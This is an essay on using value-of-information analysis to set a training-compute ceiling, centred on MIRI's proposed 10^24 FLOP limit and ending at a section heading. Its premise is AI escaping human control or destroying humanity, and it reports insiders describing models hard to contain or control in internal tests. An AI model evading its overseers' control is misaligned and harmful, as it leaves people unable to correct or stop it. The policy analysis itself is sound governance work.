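# How much better evidence about dangerous AI would be worth when setting a training-compute ceiling

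## A compute ceiling set without knowing where danger begins

A training-compute ceiling is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations anyone may use to train a single artificial intelligence model. Governments that joined an international agreement with such a ceiling would forbid every training run above it. The ceiling is meant to keep developers from building a model that could cause a catastrophe, whether by escaping human control or by helping someone make a weapon. Researchers have been drafting agreements of this kind since at least 2023. Larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, but nobody knows how large a run has to be before the resulting model is dangerous. The drafters have therefore proposed ceilings well below the compute used to train the largest models already in use.

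A low ceiling also rules out models that would have been harmless and useful. Better evidence might reduce that loss. Researchers can test what models can do, study how much AI helps people do harm, or examine the internal workings of models (a field called interpretability). Value-of-information analysis, a branch of decision theory, estimates how much such evidence is worth. It compares the results a decision-maker can expect from deciding now with those expected from deciding after seeing the evidence. For a compute ceiling, the question is how much a regime would gain by knowing more about where danger begins, and whether that knowledge would justify a higher ceiling.

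### Why limit computation at all

Training a model means running large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) compares it to the distance a car has travelled, as distinct from its speed. One Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed, according to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Totals this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A run of 10^26 FLOP is two orders of magnitude larger than one of 10^24.

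Most people who propose compute limits would rather limit capabilities directly. But a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, and by then it may be impossible to contain. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risk of AI escaping human control, makes this point in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a paper on the detailed agreement it drafted. Training compute, by contrast, can be estimated before the run starts, and outsiders who monitor the chips can check the figure. It is still a rough guide, since good data and good algorithms can make a smaller model more capable than a larger one. Heim and Koessler call it a crude proxy for capabilities and an even cruder one for risk.

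Governments have already used compute thresholds, but to trigger oversight rather than to cap training. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, an executive order of 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Heim and Koessler endorse such thresholds as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, but argue that compute alone should generally not determine which precautions a developer must take.

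Much more depends on where a ceiling is set than on where a reporting threshold is set. A reporting threshold that is too low mostly wastes paperwork and staff time, while a ceiling that is too low prevents everything the forbidden models would have done. The error is also harder to discover under a ceiling. A developer who crosses the EU's threshold can keep training and may later show that the model poses no systemic risk. Under a ceiling, the model never exists, so nobody can test it and learn that the prohibition was unnecessary.

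### The MIRI thresholds

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's example in full. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report it in advance, hand over the code and data for review, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, including those trained above the ceiling, but could not use more than 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the further training that follows a model's first large run. A technical body could change any of these numbers, subject to a veto by either government, and could exempt uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

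Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week and the ceiling in about two years. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 run costs around a million dollars.

That is small by current standards. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, the largest known training run, of xAI's model Grok 4, used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This is 500 times the proposed ceiling, and the same sixteen chips would need about a thousand years to complete it. Epoch finds that the training compute of frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Companies may have done larger runs that they have not described, and where developers disclose too little, Epoch infers a model's training compute from its performance.

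| Training compute (FLOP) | What lies there | Orders of magnitude from MIRI's ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI's monitoring begins | −2 |
| 10^23 | MIRI's limit on further training of existing models | −1 |
| 10^24 | MIRI's ceiling | 0 |
| 4 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of 2025 | +0.6 |
| 10^25 | EU threshold for extra duties | +1 |
| 10^26 | US reporting threshold, revoked in 2025 | +2 |
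| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 | +2.7 |

Many models had already exceeded the ceiling when MIRI proposed it. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement puts the number above 10^25 at about 30, starting with GPT-4.

### Why the ceiling sits below existing models

MIRI's main reason for its ceiling is ignorance of where danger begins. The team wants the world to have the most advanced AI it can have without substantially more risk of catastrophe, but when it asks how high a threshold would be too high, it answers, "Unfortunately, nobody knows." Scaling laws, the field's best-known forecasting tool, do not help much. They are measured relationships between training compute and a model's error in predicting text, and companies use them to forecast the results of large runs from smaller experiments. But companies cannot infer from a given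 prediction error whether a model could design a pathogen or automate research. The laws also assume fixed algorithms and data, and both are improving quickly.

The team also thinks frontier models may be close to some of the capabilities it fears. It notes that AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and it cites anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up research inside the companies. Tests of existing models could not settle how close they were, because testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do.

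The team therefore concludes that the world should be conservative, just as a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead, but has almost no idea how far away it is, should brake hard. Another reason for caution is that the agreement would take a year or two to come into force, and by then a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a more capable model, since the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues add that states have accepted limits below their existing arsenals before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made its signatories scrap dozens of large warships.

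None of this is a reason to choose 10^24 FLOP rather than, say, 10^25. MIRI says it is not tied to the specific thresholds, and describes adopting them as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, with the algorithms and data available before the agreement, is too little to train a superintelligence. The draft agreement defines superintelligence as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

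The same number appears in an earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), a draft written with Akash Wasil. It would have states prohibit AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, regulate those above 10^21, and review the prohibition at least once a year. To justify the cap, the companion paper, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), cites an old extrapolation by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which had computers matching the human brain in the 2020s. It also cites GPT-4's scores on professional exams, expert predictions that human-level AI could arrive within a few years, and the fact that the vast majority of AI development uses far less than 10^24 FLOP. These are reasons for urgency and for thinking that a low cap would disturb few people, but they don't show how much compute it takes to make a dangerous system. The two proposals' agreement on 10^24 is therefore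 not evidence that danger begins there. The later cap is also looser in effect, because two years of better algorithms allow more capable systems to be trained with the same compute.

### Danger-onset compute

The missing quantity is danger-onset compute, the smallest amount of training compute at which a model built with the methods of a stated date has a specified dangerous capability. The date matters because better methods lower the figure. The figure also varies by capability. A model might give real help to a would-be bioterrorist at a much smaller scale than it would need to outwit every government on Earth.

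Nobody knows how much training compute it takes to produce a dangerous model, so the threshold is best expressed as a probability distribution, which gives more weight to likelier values. Compute is measured in orders of magnitude, and the distribution's width is its standard deviation on that scale. The lower tail covers the possibility that danger begins at unexpectedly low compute. The safety margin is the distance between the ceiling and the central estimate.

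An example with invented numbers shows why the lower tail matters so much. Suppose the central estimate of where danger begins is 10^27 FLOP, and the distribution is a bell curve with a width of one order of magnitude. The probability that danger begins between 10^26 and 10^28 is then about two in three. A ceiling of 10^24 has a safety margin of three orders of magnitude, and the chance that danger begins below it is about 0.1%. Doubling the width while keeping the central estimate and the ceiling the same raises that chance to nearly 7%, about fifty times as much.

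Existing models are evidence about this distribution. If testers find no sign of the dangerous capability in a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and they missed nothing and the model used the best methods of its day, then danger-onset compute for those methods is above 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This rules out all lower values, including the whole tail below 10^24.

MIRI comes close to accepting the premise when it says in its post that frontier models "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense". That judgement accompanies the November 2025 agreement and is based on that year's models. If it is right, the ceiling is at least 2.7 orders of magnitude below the point where danger begins. The expected delay before the agreement takes effect explains only part of this gap. MIRI cites a threefold fall in required compute each year, so two years would account for about one order of magnitude. The team suspects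 that the true rate is faster, but much of the remaining gap is a hedge against being wrong about the models themselves.

A year later that hedge looked more reasonable. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on the news site Axios on 24 November, reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

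This account can't support a compute figure, because Mills gives no training compute for the models, her sources are anonymous, and "unsafe to release" covers much that falls short of superintelligence. She also writes that the internal models have not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. But the people she describes know these models better than any outside drafter could, and many of them doubt that the models are safe. That makes it harder to justify cutting off the distribution at the size of the largest existing model.

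Scher and colleagues' agreement would also be inadequate if some existing models are already dangerous. It leaves those models in use, so no ceiling on new training, however low, would remove the danger. They write that the world has to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control the running of models as well as their training.

### Two ways to be wrong

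If a ceiling is too low, the world loses the benefits of models that would have been safe, and if it is too high, someone may train a model that causes a catastrophe. MIRI says the first error would leave "a huge amount of value on the table" and the second would be very dangerous. Miotti describes the same two harms in *Taking control*, though he uses "too low" and "too high" the other way round.

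Governments can raise a ceiling that proves too low, having lost only the benefits of the years in between, but a ceiling that is too high could allow a dangerous model that may leave no chance to correct the mistake. MIRI's design also reduces the losses from a low ceiling, because people keep today's models and the technical body can exempt specialised ones. But Scher and colleagues expect that the halt may have to last for decades, and the lost benefits of better general models could be very large over that time.

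Braking hard in fog is plainly right if stopping does little harm and the driver has no way to find out where the cliff is. The fog analogy passes over the fact that a compute ceiling doesn't fully meet either condition. A long halt is expensive, and research can reveal at least something about where danger begins. How much caution is right therefore depends on what research could reveal and on how much would be lost by setting the ceiling too high or too low. MIRI argues for its thresholds qualitatively. It doesn't assign probabilities to the possible levels of compute at which danger begins, estimate the loss from either error, or calculate what better evidence would be worth. That calculation would need those probabilities and losses, along with an account of how each possible study result would change the ceiling that governments choose.

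## How the value of information is calculated

Statisticians had worked out how to do this calculation by the early 1960s, mainly for business decisions. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) sets it out for a decision-maker who can run a study before she acts. She lists the actions she could take, the possible states of the world, the studies she could run and their possible results. She then gives each state a probability and each outcome a numerical score for how good or bad it would be. From these she can calculate what each study is worth.

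### Choosing between two ceilings

Suppose a regime has to choose between a low ceiling and a high one. (A real regime could put the ceiling anywhere, but two options are enough to show the method. The numbers that follow are invented.) The low ceiling is known to be safe, and its payoff counts as 0. The high ceiling brings benefits worth 10 if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if danger begins below it. The regime puts the chance that the high ceiling is dangerous at 5%.

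If it has to decide now, the expected payoff of the high ceiling is

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 9.5 − 50 = −40.5

so it keeps the low one. It would raise the ceiling only if the chance of danger fell below about 1%, where the expected benefit and the expected loss are equal.

Now suppose the regime could find out for certain whether danger lies below the high ceiling. There is a 95% chance that it would find no danger there, and it would then raise the ceiling and gain 10. If it did find danger, it would keep the low ceiling and get 0. Its expected payoff before finding out is therefore 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. Without the information it would get 0, so the value of perfect information is 9.5.

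In general, write a for an action, θ for the true state of the world and u(a, θ) for the payoff. E is an average weighted by probability, and max means choosing the best action. Then

value of perfect information = E[ max u(a, θ) ] − max E[ u(a, θ) ]

In the first term, the decision-maker learns the state and then picks the best action for it, while in the second she has to pick a single action for all the states.

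The value of perfect information is an upper limit on what any study is worth, because no study can reveal more than the whole truth. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, emphasized this limit in his 1966 paper "Information Value Theory", reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984). He called perfect information "clairvoyance" and compared it to the Carnot engine, the ideal heat engine against which engineers judge real ones. For example, a company shouldn't pay a cost accountant more than clairvoyance would be worth.

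Perfect information would be worth 9.5 whether the loss from the catastrophe were a thousand or a million. The regime already avoids the catastrophe by keeping the low ceiling, so perfect information can only recover the benefits forgone under that ceiling. The size of the loss does affect the value of an imperfect test, because a regime that relies on one will sometimes raise the ceiling by mistake.

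### A test that makes mistakes

Two numbers describe such a test. Its sensitivity is the probability that it detects a dangerous capability that is present, and its specificity is the probability that it gives a clean result when there is nothing to find. If both are 90%, the four possible combinations have these probabilities:

| | Clean result | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| High ceiling is safe | 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 | 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 |
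| Danger lies below it | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 |

After an alarm, the chance of danger is 0.045 out of 0.14, or 32%, and the regime keeps the low ceiling. After a clean result it is 0.005 out of 0.86, or about 0.6%. That is below the 1% break-even point, so the regime raises the ceiling. Its expected payoff before the test is

0.855 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 8.55 − 5 = 3.55

and since it would otherwise get 0, the test is worth 3.55. The general formula, with z for the result of the study, is

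value of a study = E[ max E[ u(a, θ) | z ] ] − max E[ u(a, θ) ]

The inner average uses the probabilities updated on the result z, and the outer average is over all the results the study might give. Raiffa and Schlaifer call this the expected value of sample information.

With a sensitivity of 80% the test misses twice as many dangers. A clean result now comes with danger 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 of the time, and raising the ceiling after it would bring 8.55 − 10 = −1.45. The chance of danger after a clean result is about 1.2%, which is still too high. The regime keeps the low ceiling whatever the test finds, and the test is worth nothing. (It isn't worth −1.45, because nobody has to act on it.)

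At the break-even sensitivity, s, the expected benefit of raising the ceiling after a clean result equals the expected loss. Solving 8.55 = 50 × (1 − s) gives s = 0.829, or about 83%.

| Sensitivity (specificity 90%) | Expected payoff if the regime raises the ceiling after a clean result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −16.45 | 0 |
| 80% | −1.45 | 0 |
| 85% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 90% | 3.55 | 3.55 |
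| 95% | 6.05 | 6.05 |
| 100% | 8.55 | 8.55 |

A research programme that raised sensitivity from 50% to 80% would more than halve the number of missed dangers, but it would be worth nothing to this regime unless it led to further improvement. The next ten points, from 80% to 90%, are worth 3.55. With most goods, by contrast, the first units are worth the most. Bagh and Kusunose (2019), in *On the Economic Value of Signals*, give conditions under which each further unit of information is worth more than the one before, and call information a very peculiar good for that reason.

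False alarms matter much less here than missed dangers. Above the break-even point, an extra percentage point of sensitivity is worth 0.5, and an extra point of specificity is worth less than 0.1. A test with 80% sensitivity would be worthless even if it never gave a false alarm, since 9.5 − 10 is negative.

The break-even sensitivity also rises with the size of the loss. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, a loss of 10,000, the break-even sensitivity would be about 98%. MIRI most fears the destruction of humanity, and a loss of only a hundred times the benefits looks modest for that outcome, so 83% is probably a lenient requirement. The requirement depends on the regime's own probabilities and payoffs, so a conventional standard of statistical significance can't replace this calculation. Raiffa and Schlaifer complained that people treated the customary 5% and 95% levels with the "superstitious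 awe" that others feel for the number 13.

### Why free evidence cannot hurt a single decision-maker

None of the values in the table is negative, and the same is true of any decision that fits the formula. Whatever the study finds, the decision-maker can still choose the action that looked best without it, so her best option after seeing the result is at least as good, by her own estimate, as that action. Averaged over all the results the study might give, the original action is worth the same as it was before the study. Seeing the result first therefore cannot lower her expected payoff.

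The British statistician I. J. Good published a famous version of this proof in 1967. The Cambridge philosopher Ramsey had already shown that free knowledge is worth having in expectation, in a note published sixty years after his death, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990). Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

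The same argument shows that evidence is worthless if the old action is still the best one after every possible result. Suppose a study could only move the chance of danger from 5% to either 3% or 7%. The high ceiling would be the wrong choice at both figures, so the regime should pay nothing for the study. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, a tutorial for public health modellers, make the same point about choosing between policies. They also explain that researchers who only want a good estimate can value a study by how much they expect it to reduce the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. A study can be expected to reduce the variance a lot and still be worth nothing to a regime that has to pick a ceiling, because no result would change its choice.

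In *Comparison of Experiments*, the mathematician David Blackwell (1951) defined study A as more informative than study B if, in every decision problem, people can achieve with A any expected losses they can achieve with B. He proved that this holds whenever someone with A's result could produce the equivalent of B's by adding random noise to it. Having no study is the extreme case, since anyone can discard A's result.

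*Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) shows that when there are only two possible states, as in the ceiling example, the comparison between tests depends on the two kinds of error. A test with higher sensitivity and higher specificity is at least as good for every regime. If each test is better on one measure, the ranking can depend on the stakes. In the example, a test with 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity would be worth 5.7 − 2.5 = 3.2, slightly less than the 3.55 for the test with 90% on both. But if the catastrophe cost 2,000, the 90% test would be worth nothing and the other test 0.7. Regimes that disagree about how bad the catastrophe would be could reasonably want different tests.

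Good's proof assumes that the decision-maker maximises her expected payoff and revises her probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. It also assumes that gathering the evidence changes nothing else that affects her payoff. Schwarz (2021), in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the general conclusion "clearly false" and re-examines the proof's assumptions. For a compute ceiling, the assumption about gathering evidence is a serious limitation, because training a model above the ceiling to test it could itself cause the catastrophe. The proof also covers only one decision-maker, and a group of rivals can end up worse off when they all learn the same fact.

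Another difficulty arises if the regime can't settle on a probability. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not carry over to people with imprecise beliefs, at least under the plausible existing theories of how such people should decide. Governments might agree only that the chance of danger lies between 1% and 20%. They could still run the calculation at both ends of the range. If a test is worth running at 1% but not at 20%, its value depends on a disagreement that the calculation can't resolve.

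### Learning one thing at a time

Few studies try to answer the whole question. One might measure how much a model helps a novice make a weapon, while another tracks how fast training methods are improving. To see which question deserves the money, analysts calculate what it would be worth to know a single input perfectly while everything else stayed uncertain. If φ is that input,

value of knowing φ = E[ max E[ u(a, θ) | φ ] ] − max E[ u(a, θ) ]

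This formula is the same as the one for a study, except that the result is the exact value of φ. It gives the most that any research bearing only on φ could be worth.

Howard illustrated the calculation with a company bidding for a contract. The company doesn't know its own cost, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, or its competitors' lowest bid, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. The two are independent. Without further information, its best bid is 1.25, with an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its own cost would add only 1/96, while knowing the lowest competing bid would add 27/96, doubling the profit. The range of competing bids is only twice as wide as the range of costs, but knowing the bid is worth 27 times as much. A company that knows the lowest competing bid can bid just below it, or stay out if it is too low, whereas a company that knows only its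 own cost still doesn't know whether it will win. The value of removing an uncertainty is therefore not proportional to its width, and the largest uncertainty is not always the one most worth reducing.

Knowing both would add 29/96, a little more than the two separate values put together. In the ceiling example the effect can be much stronger. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity is worth nothing alone. Suppose the regime runs two of them, whose errors are independent, and raises the ceiling only if both come back clean. Both would miss a real danger just 4% of the time, and both would pass a safe ceiling 81% of the time. The pair is worth

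0.95 × 0.81 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.04 × 1,000 = 7.7 − 2 = 5.7

which is more than the single test with 90% on both measures. Everything depends on the independence. If both tests have the same blind spot, so that whatever one misses the other misses too, then two clean results are no more reassuring than one and the pair is worth nothing. Values can also add up to less than their sum: two perfect tests are worth 9.5 together, the same as one. A regime that prices its studies separately and adds up the results can therefore go wrong in either direction.

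### Subtracting cost and delay

A study is worth running only if its value exceeds its cost:

net gain = value of the study − cost of the study

The value of information and the cost of getting it have to be in the same unit, which needn't be money. Raiffa and Schlaifer give the example of a clinic director deciding whether to adopt a new drug. The director can measure the benefit in patients cured, and the main cost of a longer trial by its effect on cures among the patients who take part.

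Delay also reduces the value of evidence, because the benefits of a better decision start later and the decision may soon be out of date. Health economists usually allow for this by counting how many people the decision will affect while it still applies. *Home Telemonitoring and a Diagnostic Algorithm in the Management of Heart Failure*, a Dutch cost-effectiveness analysis, assumed that its recommendation would hold for five years. It multiplied the value of perfect information per patient by the number of eligible patients, which was expected to rise from 53,140 in 2020 to 61,019 in 2024, and discounted the total by 4% a year.

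For the ceiling, suppose the benefit of 10 comes from ten years of better models, at one unit a year, and the 90% test takes two years to run. The regime keeps the low ceiling while it waits, so a safe high ceiling now brings only 8. A catastrophe would be just as bad two years later, so the loss stays at 1,000. The value of the test falls to

0.855 × 8 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 6.84 − 5 = 1.84

The delay reduces the benefits by a fifth but the value of the test by nearly half. If running the test also costs the equivalent of 1, the net gain is 0.84, and the sensitivity needed to make it worthwhile rises from 83% to about 88%.

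## What a narrower estimate does to the best ceiling

A regime that can set its ceiling at any level has to choose a safety margin, and it needs a wider margin when it is less certain of the danger threshold. A simple model gives the size of that margin and the value of a study that narrows the estimate of that threshold. All the numbers in the model are invented to show how the calculation behaves.

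### The best safety margin

Suppose the regime's beliefs about danger-onset compute follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, on a scale of orders of magnitude. The centre is m and the width is s, so m = 27 means a central estimate of 10^27 FLOP. The ceiling is c on the same scale. Each tenfold rise in the ceiling is worth 1 unit, and a ceiling above the danger point costs L units. The expected payoff is

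c − L × Φ((c − m)/s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below a point z widths above its centre. At the ceiling, z is (c − m)/s, which is negative when the ceiling is below the central estimate. (The symbols s, z and φ had other meanings in the earlier formulas.)

If the regime raises its ceiling by a hundredth of an order of magnitude, it gains 0.01 units. It also takes on a little more risk, because the danger point might lie in the thin slice of compute it has just allowed. Near the ceiling, the probability of danger per order of magnitude is φ(z)/s, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The regime should keep raising the ceiling until L × φ(z)/s reaches 1, so the best ceiling satisfies

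φ(z) = s/L, with z negative

The equation also has a solution with z positive, but that is a low point of the expected payoff. Since φ(z) = 0.399 × e^(−z²/2), the best margin is

m − c = s × |z| = s × √(2 ln(0.399 × L/s))

Take a central estimate of 10^27, a width of 1.5 and a loss of 100. Then s/L is 0.015 and z is −2.56, which gives a margin of 3.8 orders of magnitude and a ceiling of 10^23.2 FLOP. The chance that danger begins below it is 0.5%. The expected payoff is 23.16 − 0.52, or about 22.6. (The ceiling comes out close to MIRI's 10^24 only because of the numbers chosen.)

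Setting the ceiling too high is much worse than setting it too low. The regime would lose 8.4 units if its ceiling were two orders of magnitude above the best one, compared with 1.5 units if it were two orders of magnitude below.

With perfect information, the regime would set the ceiling just below the danger point, wherever that was. Its payoff would average 27, compared with 22.6 without that information, so perfect information is worth 4.4 units. That equals the benefit of raising the ceiling by 4.4 orders of magnitude at no risk.

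### Halving the width

If a study halves the width to 0.75 and the central estimate stays at 10^27, z becomes −2.82 and the margin shrinks to 2.1 orders of magnitude. The best ceiling rises about fiftyfold, to 10^24.9. Even so, the risk falls by half, to 0.24%.

The central estimate will almost certainly move, however. The variance before the study equals the expected variance after it plus the variance of the shift in the central estimate. Here 1.5² = 0.75² + 1.30², so the shift has a standard deviation of 1.30 orders of magnitude. A study that changed the regime's confidence without ever changing its central estimate would give it no information about where the danger point is.

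About 9% of the time, the central estimate falls by more than 1.7 orders of magnitude, which puts the new ceiling below the old one despite the smaller margin. About 8% of the time, the new ceiling is above 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's training run. Governments that pay for such a study hoping for a higher ceiling will sometimes get a lower one, and they should still adopt it.

After the study, the payoff is the new central estimate minus 2.4 units, where 2.1 is the margin and 0.24 is the expected loss from the remaining risk. Before the study, the deduction was 4.4 units. Upward and downward shifts in the central estimate cancel out in the average payoff, so the study is worth the difference between the two deductions, or 2.0 units. About 1.7 of that comes from the higher average ceiling and 0.3 from the lower risk.

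Other reductions in width give the following values.

| Width after the study | Best ceiling if the central estimate stays at 10^27 | Chance that danger begins below it | Value of the study (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (no study) | 10^23.2 | 0.52% | 0 |
| 1.0 | 10^24.3 | 0.33% | 1.3 |
| 0.75 | 10^24.9 | 0.24% | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 10^25.5 | 0.15% | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 10^26.2 | 0.07% | 3.5 |
| 0 | 10^27 | 0 | 4.4 |

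The value is nearly proportional to the reduction in width, so a study that cut the width by a tenth would still be worth 0.4 units. A regime that can choose from a continuous range of ceilings can respond to a small change in its beliefs with a small change in its ceiling. But in the choice between two ceilings, a test with 80% sensitivity was worth nothing, because no result could justify the jump to the higher one. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) finds that very small amounts of information generally have positive value when the range of actions is continuous. The exceptions are some very uninformative signals with only two possible results.

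Real agreements may be less flexible. If governments would reopen negotiations only to move the ceiling by a factor of ten or more, most small studies would not change it, and the situation would resemble the two-ceiling case.

Halving the width would also be hard for one study. For normal distributions, precision is one divided by the variance, and the precision of new evidence adds to the precision of the regime's existing estimate. Halving the width quadruples the precision, so the study has to supply three times as much precision as the existing estimate. In the example, it would have to measure danger-onset compute with a standard error of 0.87 orders of magnitude, a factor of about seven.

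### Higher stakes

A loss of 100 units means the catastrophe would cancel out the benefit of a hundred tenfold increases in the ceiling. This loss is low for human extinction, so the next table varies it and keeps the initial width at 1.5.

| Loss from crossing the danger point (units) | Best ceiling, width 1.5 | Best ceiling, width 0.75 | Value of perfect information | Value of halving the width |
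|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^24.9 | 10^25.6 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 10^23.2 | 10^24.9 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 10^22.0 | 10^24.3 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 10^21.0 | 10^23.9 | 6.3 | 3.0 |

Making the loss ten times as large raises the value of halving the width only from 2.0 to 2.6 units. As in the choice between two ceilings, the study mainly recovers benefits that would otherwise be lost to caution. Those benefits grow only as fast as the margin, which grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the loss. Even if the loss were a million units, halving the width would be worth only 3.8 units.

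When the assumed loss from a catastrophe rises from 100 to 10,000, the best initial ceiling falls by more than a factor of 100, but the value of the study rises by only half. Governments that disagree about how bad the catastrophe would be may therefore agree more easily on a research budget than on a ceiling, provided they have the same beliefs about where danger begins and put the same value on a tenfold rise in the ceiling.

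### Is every tenfold increase worth the same?

In the model, going from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP brings as much benefit as going from 10^26 to 10^27. Scaling laws give this assumption some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that a tenfold increase in training compute tends to improve performance by a predictable amount, and that the relationship has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. But scaling laws predict technical measures of performance, and economic returns may not follow the same pattern. The report's example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though its technical improvements matched the scaling laws.

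*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale by combining their scores on 38 tests. The best models rose steadily on this scale, by about 0.55 points a year. Training compute also grew by a steady factor each year, so a straight line between capability and the logarithm of compute fits the history reasonably well. But better algorithms caused part of the rise, so compute alone would have raised capability by less.

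Usefulness may not follow a straight line just because scores on that scale do. Ho and colleagues also matched their scores to the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. A gain of 0.55 points corresponds to tasks about 7.6 times as long. If the benefits of AI depend on being able to hand over long projects, each tenfold increase in compute might be worth more than the last.

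An experiment on office work found much smaller gains. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks that took about 25 minutes, and randomly assigned them one of 13 AI models or none. A tenfold increase in a model's training compute went with a 6.3% reduction in the time taken. On that measure, the 2.0 units from halving the width would be equivalent to people finishing such tasks in about 12% less time. The regression assumes a constant percentage saving for each tenfold increase, so it doesn't test whether the saving is constant.

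The same experiment suggests that the benefits depend on how people use the models. The quality of the models' own work rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the quality of work that people did with their help did not improve from one generation of models to the next. The participants had only a basic chat interface, so Merali says the results may understate what the models could do on tasks that need other software.

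Diminishing benefits would greatly reduce the value of evidence. Suppose that, around the best ceiling in the example, each tenfold increase in compute were worth half as much as the one before. The best ceiling without a study would stay at 10^23.2, but perfect information would be worth only 1.8 units instead of 4.4, because the regime would gain much less from allowing higher levels of compute. Accelerating benefits would make evidence more valuable.

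### Danger without a sharp starting point

The model also assumes that danger begins at one exact amount of compute. But developers start each training run with random parameters, so two runs of the same size on the same data can produce models with different skills.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of random starting points to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the results fell into two groups: models that could do the longer sums and models that mostly couldn't. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs rose gradually. They found a similar split when they reset the final layers of a language model with half a billion parameters and retrained it 80 times. Some copies learned to answer multiple-choice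 questions in the required format and others didn't, while a model three times as large learned reliably.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds the same kind of randomness within training. It follows models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starting points for each size, and traces sudden gains to the moment a model learns which parts of its input to connect for a given task. All these models are tiny compared with frontier models, and nobody has repeated a frontier run hundreds of times to see how much the results vary.

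Research on the average danger point cannot remove the uncertainty that this randomness creates. Suppose the chance of a run producing the dangerous capability rises along a bell-shaped curve with a width of 0.5 orders of magnitude. The regime then faces a total width of √(1.5² + 0.5²) = 1.58. Halving its uncertainty about the midpoint would be worth 1.8 units, only slightly less than before. But knowing the midpoint exactly would be worth 2.9 units instead of 4.4, because the regime would still need a margin for unusually capable runs.

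That calculation covers a single run. If each run just below the ceiling had a 2% chance of producing the capability, and developers did 50 such runs with independent results, the chance of at least one dangerous model would be 64%. Regulators who permit many runs therefore need to know the compute level at which the capability first becomes possible, which may be far below the level at which it becomes likely.

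A gradual improvement can also look sudden because of how people measure it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) considers a task with r steps, all of which have to succeed. If each step succeeds with probability q, the whole task succeeds with probability q^r. With 20 steps, raising q from 80% to 95% raises the success rate from about 1% to 36%. A researcher can remove this apparent jump by scoring each step separately, but one failed step may still ruin an attempt to build a weapon. For some dangers, then, a fairly sharp threshold may be the right description even when the underlying skill improves smoothly.

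### A loss that happens only once

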